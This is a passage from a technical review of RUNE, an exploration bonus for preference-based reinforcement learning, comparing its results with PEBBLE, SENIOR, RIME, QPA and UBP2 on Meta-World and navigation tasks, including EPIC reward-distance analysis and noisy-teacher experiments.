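Liang and colleagues made their largest cut in feedback on Window Close, from 50 questions per session to 10. PEBBLE's final success rate fell substantially, but RUNE still learned faster than PEBBLE and ended with a higher success rate.

A fivefold cut is a harder test of feedback efficiency than halving the budget. It also differs in keeping the sessions spread over the whole of training, so the teacher can still respond to whatever the bonus leads the arm to find. This schedule may suit RUNE best. The evidence is again five runs per condition, on a single task.

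Liang and colleagues also trained ensembles of three, five and seven reward networks on Door Open and found that RUNE learned about equally fast with each. Three networks therefore seem to be enough on this task, which limits the computation RUNE needs. But PEBBLE alone already opens the door every time with 4,000 comparisons, so a better estimate of uncertainty could have done little to improve the results.

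### Whether the learned reward was more accurate

RUNE's bonus is meant to lead to better questions and so to a more accurate reward model. To check this, Liang and colleagues measured how far the learned reward was from the true one using the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

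Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because two rewards can differ a great deal and still make the same behaviour best. The true Meta-World reward might run from 0 to 10, for example, while the learned one stays between −1 and 1. EPIC ignores such differences in two steps. It first removes any potential shaping, meaning any part of the reward with the form

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

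where $s$ and $s'$ are the current and next states, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Shaping of this kind pays the agent for entering a state with high $\Phi$ and charges it for leaving, so it never changes which policy is best. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions (a state, an action and the next state) and converts it into a distance:

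$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Adding a constant to either reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the correlation.

On Door Open, the reward learned with RUNE approached the true reward faster than PEBBLE's did and ended up closer to it. This is the only direct evidence that the bonus improves the reward model as well as the policy. Liang and colleagues include curves for other tasks in the appendix, but they did not measure how close the learned reward came to the true reward with rival bonuses. The improvement could therefore come from seeing more varied behaviour, whether or not reward disagreement guides the exploration.

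The result also depends on which states and actions are used to measure it. Liang and colleagues collected theirs from an arm that moved at random, which they describe as giving uniform and wide coverage. But *B-Pref*, which shares two authors with RUNE, justifies pre-training on the grounds that a random policy covers the states poorly. A randomly moving arm will rarely pull a door open, so the distance mostly reflects how well the networks score aimless movement. Gleave and colleagues find that EPIC gives similar results across a range of transition sets, including random ones. But they prove that a low distance guarantees good behaviour only if the set covers the transitions that the best policies go through, which here include the door opening.

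Another known weakness of EPIC probably matters less here. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that EPIC removes shaping by pairing states at random, including states that no real movement could connect. Learned rewards can be very inaccurate on these impossible transitions, and in the paper's experiments this sometimes made EPIC useless for comparing them. RUNE's networks score only the current state and action, so they are never evaluated on such transitions.

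## How RUNE fared in other groups' tests

Several other groups have since used RUNE as a baseline. Most were proposing a rival method, so they had more reason to tune their own algorithm carefully than to tune RUNE. Their comparisons of RUNE with PEBBLE are easier to trust, because they had little to gain by favouring either one. All the RUNE results below come from experiments with a scripted teacher.

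### Does the gain over PEBBLE hold?

In the original experiments, PEBBLE often had enough comparisons to succeed without RUNE. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, allowed far fewer comparisons on six Meta-World tasks, with an error-free teacher and five training runs per method. On the three tasks that both papers cover, they allowed at most half the smallest number that Liang and colleagues had tried. The table gives average success rates after a million steps.

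| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | Meta-Reward-Net with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 250 | 82% | 54% | 60% | 76% |
| Window Close | 250 | 60% | 80% | 66% | 80% |
| Handle Press | 250 | 42% | 58% | 62% | 76% |
| Window Open | 250 | 20% | 60% | 44% | 78% |
| Door Open | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 38% | 42% |
| Door Unlock | 1,000 | 52% | 48% | 52% | 66% |
| Average | | 53% | 60% | 54% | 70% |

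RUNE's average is seven points higher than PEBBLE's, but nearly all of that gap comes from Window Open. Without that task, RUNE averages 60% and PEBBLE 59%. RUNE is ahead on three tasks, tied on one and behind on two, including Door Lock, where it trails by a wide margin.

The two methods also chose their questions differently. The appendix lists disagreement sampling for RUNE and, for PEBBLE, an entropy-based scheme that Ni and colleagues describe as picking clips whose states lie far apart. Some of the difference in results, whichever method did better, could therefore come from the questions rather than from RUNE's exploration bonus.

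The last two columns avoid this problem, because both methods used disagreement sampling. Meta-Reward-Net is a 2022 method by Runze Liu and colleagues. It trains the agent's value estimates on the learned reward, checks how well those estimates predict the teacher's answers, and adjusts the reward model to improve the match. Adding RUNE raised the success rate on all six tasks, by 4 to 34 points. This is the best independent evidence that the bonus helps. Tuning weakens this evidence a little, as it did for the original results. By the same rough calculation, a useless bonus would lead on all six tasks about 18% of the time.

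Ni and colleagues also tested policies on a real robot arm. They adjusted the simulator to resemble their laboratory, retrained every method in it, and took the best policy from all the training runs. Each policy then made 20 attempts at each of four tasks, opening and closing a door and a box, with no further training. RUNE's policies succeeded in 35 of the 80 attempts and PEBBLE's in 27. Meta-Reward-Net's policies succeeded in 46 with RUNE and 40 without it.

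These trials mostly measure how well one selected policy works with a real camera and arm, which better exploration during training doesn't obviously improve. RUNE's policy opened the door every time in simulation and 8 times out of 20 in the laboratory, where PEBBLE's opened it 10 times.

Driss and colleagues found no sign of a gain from RUNE in tests with far fewer comparisons, where the teacher answered between 4 and 20 questions in total. They consider Meta-World a poor test of learning from people because its tasks often need 2,000 to 3,000 answers, so they used two small navigation tasks instead. The agent has to cross an open square to the opposite corner in one task and find its way through a maze in the other.

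RUNE's mean score was below PEBBLE's in six of the eight combinations of task and budget. With 16 comparisons in the maze, for example, RUNE scored 66 and PEBBLE 91 (higher is better). The standard deviations over five runs were 39 and 50 or more, so this difference could easily be chance, and the other gaps are just as uncertain.

The open square is also a weak test of exploration, because the agent can cross it in ten moves. The maze is a fairer test, and RUNE trailed there at three of the four budgets. One possible reason is that, after only two or four answers from the teacher, much of the reward networks' disagreement comes from their random starting weights, which have no bearing on where the next answer would help.

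### Does the bonus lead to the right places?

On Door Lock, where RUNE did worst relative to PEBBLE, Ni and colleagues mapped where the gripper went during training. Within 200,000 steps, the gripper's movements were concentrated around the lock with their own bonus, but showed no clear concentration there with RUNE. They attribute this to RUNE encouraging exploration wherever the reward is uncertain, whether or not those places matter to the task.

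The maps fit that explanation but can't establish it. They cover only one task and leave out PEBBLE, so they don't show whether RUNE led the arm away from the lock or just failed to bring it closer.

The bonus in *SENIOR* starts from a different idea, which is to send the arm to places that the teacher seems to like and that it has rarely visited. For a gripper position $p$, it calculates

$$g(p) = \frac{\hat f_{\mathcal P}(p)}{\hat f_{\mathcal E}(p)}$$

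where $\hat f_{\mathcal P}$ is the density of positions in a sample of the preference data and $\hat f_{\mathcal E}$ is their density in a sample of the arm's experience. Suppose two positions both have a preference density of 0.6, but the arm has visited one of them often (density 0.6) and the other rarely (0.1). Their ratios are 1 and 6, so the second earns the larger bonus. The method rescales the ratios to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies them by a weight that decays in the same way as RUNE's.

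This bonus falls as the arm keeps returning to a place, whereas RUNE's changes only when the reward networks do. But the falling bonus relies on the teacher having already seen something similar. If no clip shows the gripper near the lock, the preference density there is close to zero, so the formula gives the arm no clear incentive to go there. RUNE's bonus can, in principle, be high in a place the teacher has never judged.

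The full *SENIOR* method averaged 97% when combined with Meta-Reward-Net, against 70% for RUNE with Meta-Reward-Net. Besides its new bonus, *SENIOR* also chooses its questions differently, picking pairs of clips in which the gripper moves a lot and in clearly different directions. Removing either the bonus or this selection method made learning slower, so the bonus alone doesn't explain the whole gap.

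Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, raise a broader doubt about seeking out uncertainty. They investigated why carefully chosen questions often do little better than random ones. In a simple navigation task, they found that the clips PEBBLE showed the teacher mostly came from places its current policy was not visiting. Answers about those clips may improve the reward model as a whole, but they do little for an agent that no longer visits those places.

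Their remedy, called QPA, draws its questions from the agent's most recent experience and trains the policy on it more often. When they took 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole replay buffer instead, agents on simulated walking tasks learned less from the same number of answers.

This argument weakens the original finding that RUNE's learned reward was more accurate, because accuracy on random movements may matter little to a half-trained policy. But it doesn't show that RUNE's bonus is harmful. Hu and colleagues changed which past clips the teacher saw, while RUNE changes what the agent does next. If the bonus takes the arm somewhere the reward models disagree, clips from there are recent experience, so QPA would select them. Hu and colleagues suggest that their method could work alongside exploration methods such as RUNE.

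QPA has also had mixed results in later tests. In the *SENIOR* tests it averaged 53%, the same as PEBBLE and below RUNE. In the maze used by Driss and colleagues, it got stuck in a region that had looked promising after the first few answers.

Driss and colleagues suspect the ensemble itself is the problem. Their method, *PB²*, trains three agents at once. One maximises the learned reward. The other two earn extra reward for going where a separate network can tell them apart from the other agents, provided they score at least 90% as well as the first agent. With 20 comparisons in the maze, *PB²* scored 146, against 90 for RUNE.

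They tested whether a reward ensemble could supply the same variety by removing the extra reward and giving each agent its own reward network to maximise. This is a simple form of posterior sampling, in which an agent picks one plausible version of the unknown reward and acts as though it were true. If the networks represented the range of still-plausible rewards well, the agents would pursue different goals. But in the navigation example, the networks soon looked very similar, and the agents' paths overlapped heavily. On walking tasks, this version performed much like QPA, which does not use reward uncertainty.

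If the same thing happens in RUNE, its bonus will fade almost everywhere after a few rounds of questions, and RUNE will behave like PEBBLE. That would explain some of the small differences between the two methods. But the evidence is indirect, because the experiment tested whether whole policies differed, while RUNE's bonus requires only some disagreement about individual states and actions. The navigation scores are also less clear-cut than the walking results, since posterior sampling had a higher mean than QPA at five of the eight budgets. The ensemble may therefore still hold some useful information when answers are very scarce.

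### Does RUNE survive wrong answers?

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reported the first substantial test of RUNE with an unreliable teacher. The scripted teacher reversed the correct answer at random, with five error rates up to 30%. They ran each method ten times on three walking tasks and three Meta-World tasks, using disagreement sampling throughout. Averaged over the error rates, RUNE did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks.

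*RIME* handles such errors by ignoring answers that differ too sharply from the reward model's prediction and reversing the most implausible ones. On Button Press it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 50% for PEBBLE and 27% for RUNE.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used the same six tasks. Unlike most of the groups here, they were studying teachers' mistakes rather than proposing a new algorithm. Their results for random errors can be roughly compared with those from 2024. In the table below, the 2026 figures are averages over error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, with five runs at each rate. Percentages are success rates, and the other figures are total reward per episode.

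| Task | PEBBLE, Cheng and colleagues | RUNE, Cheng and colleagues | PEBBLE, Li and colleagues | RUNE, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 692 | 584 | 654 | 630 |
| Cheetah Run | 605 | 424 | 562 | 581 |
| Quadruped Walk | 209 | 153 | 191 | 193 |
| Button Press | 50% | 27% | 1,193 | 1,123 |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 15% | 394 | 342 |
| Hammer | 26% | 12% | 1,508 | 1,313 |

In the newer results, RUNE is slightly ahead on two tasks and somewhat behind on four. The first three rows are the most informative because both groups used the same measure for them. Their scores for PEBBLE differ by less than 10%, but Li and colleagues got 37% more reward from RUNE on Cheetah Run and 26% more on Quadruped Walk. A difference in how the groups ran RUNE may therefore explain much of its poor results in 2024, and the decay rate is an obvious candidate.

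People don't make mistakes purely at random, and Li and colleagues mainly studied errors that follow a pattern. In some tests, the teacher was more likely to choose wrongly between two similar clips. In others, it erred more often when the clips differed greatly in the force or movement involved, or when the reward model predicted a near tie. They also tested combinations of these patterns and random errors, for a total of eight kinds of error, each at four rates from 10% to 40%.

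Across the six tasks, this gives 192 comparisons between RUNE and PEBBLE, and RUNE has the higher mean in 93 of them. With random errors alone, it leads in 12 of 24. RUNE does worst when the errors fall on near ties, leading in 8 of 24, but with eight kinds of error, chance would produce at least one result that low nearly half the time. Li and colleagues remark that RUNE "tends to be the most stable" of the four algorithms they compared on Cheetah Run, but their full results show no general advantage or disadvantage relative to PEBBLE.

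The reasons errors might hurt RUNE more than PEBBLE are still hypothetical. Cheng and colleagues suggest that methods designed to learn from few answers depend too much on each answer being right. Another possibility is that contradictory answers keep the reward networks in disagreement. The bonus would then send the agent back to states where the teacher is inconsistent, and more answers might not resolve the disagreement. Comparing the size of the bonus across states, with and without errors, would test this directly.

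The question matters because people's error rates can be high. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to judge clips of a simulated robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts. The researchers used these answers to train RIME and PEBBLE, but not RUNE.

A reward model can also go wrong when every answer is right, if its input contains too much irrelevant information. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025) added many random numbers to the state that the agent receives. Letting the networks drop weak input connections and grow new ones during training improved RUNE, PEBBLE and SURF over 14 runs each, so RUNE's bonus evidently doesn't remove the need to work out which inputs matter.

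### Is reward uncertainty the right kind?

An agent can also be uncertain about the dynamics (how each action changes the state) or about a state's value (how much reward will eventually follow from it). *UBP2*, the planning method by Nabail and colleagues, uses both of these kinds of uncertainty as well as uncertainty about the reward. Its agent learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to predict the results of sequences of 7 or 11 actions. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards, the estimated value of the final state and a bonus for each kind of uncertainty. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

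On ten Meta-World tasks with 500 to 10,000 comparisons, *UBP2* averaged 76.1, Meta-Reward-Net 61.6 and RUNE 60.8. RUNE was slightly ahead on one task, pressing a coffee machine's button, but far behind on Drawer Open, where it scored 35.9 against 77.7. These results don't include PEBBLE, so they can't show whether RUNE's bonus helped.

These scores are averages over all of training. An agent that fails for the first 500,000 steps and succeeds every time for the next 500,000 would score 50, despite a final success rate of 100%. RUNE's 41.7 on Door Open is therefore consistent with the perfect final success rate that Liang and colleagues reported with the same 2,000 comparisons, but it suggests that RUNE took a long time to reach it.

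Most of *UBP2*'s lead seems to come from its use of uncertainty. With no uncertainty bonus and with questions chosen in the usual way, the same planner scored 62.6, barely more than RUNE. Nabail and colleagues then switched the parts on and off separately, with five runs for each version. In the table, "optimistic questions" are pairs of clips chosen for both high predicted preference and high disagreement between the reward networks.

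| Uncertainty used in planning | Optimistic questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, dynamics and value | Yes | 76.1 |
| Dynamics and value | Yes | 75.5 |
| Reward and dynamics | Yes | 74.3 |
| Reward and value | Yes | 69.8 |
| Value only | Yes | 72.5 |
| Dynamics only | Yes | 70.8 |
| Reward only | Yes | 67.7 |
| Reward, dynamics and value | No | 69.3 |
| None | No | 62.6 |

Removing reward uncertainty from the planner lowers the score by only 0.6 points, while removing uncertainty about the dynamics lowers it by 6.3. Of the three kinds of uncertainty, reward uncertainty helps least when used alone. Its 5.1-point gain over the plain planner may come partly or entirely from the better questions, because no version combined optimistic questions with a planner that ignored uncertainty.

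The results are noisy, and the averages don't show the large differences between tasks. Without reward uncertainty, the score rose from 70.7 to 84.5 on Door Open but fell from 77.7 to 68.3 on Drawer Open.

The version that planned without reward uncertainty still used disagreement between reward networks to choose questions. Its value networks also carried some of the same information, since each learned from a different reward network's predictions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reward uncertainty is nearly useless. In this system, it may be more useful for deciding what to ask than for deciding where to explore.

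The reward-only version also differs from RUNE. *UBP2* adds its reward-uncertainty bonus only over the 7 or 11 steps it simulates and leaves the bonus out of its value estimates, whereas RUNE's policy can learn to seek out states with uncertain rewards much further away. The two methods also use different formulas to measure reward uncertainty.
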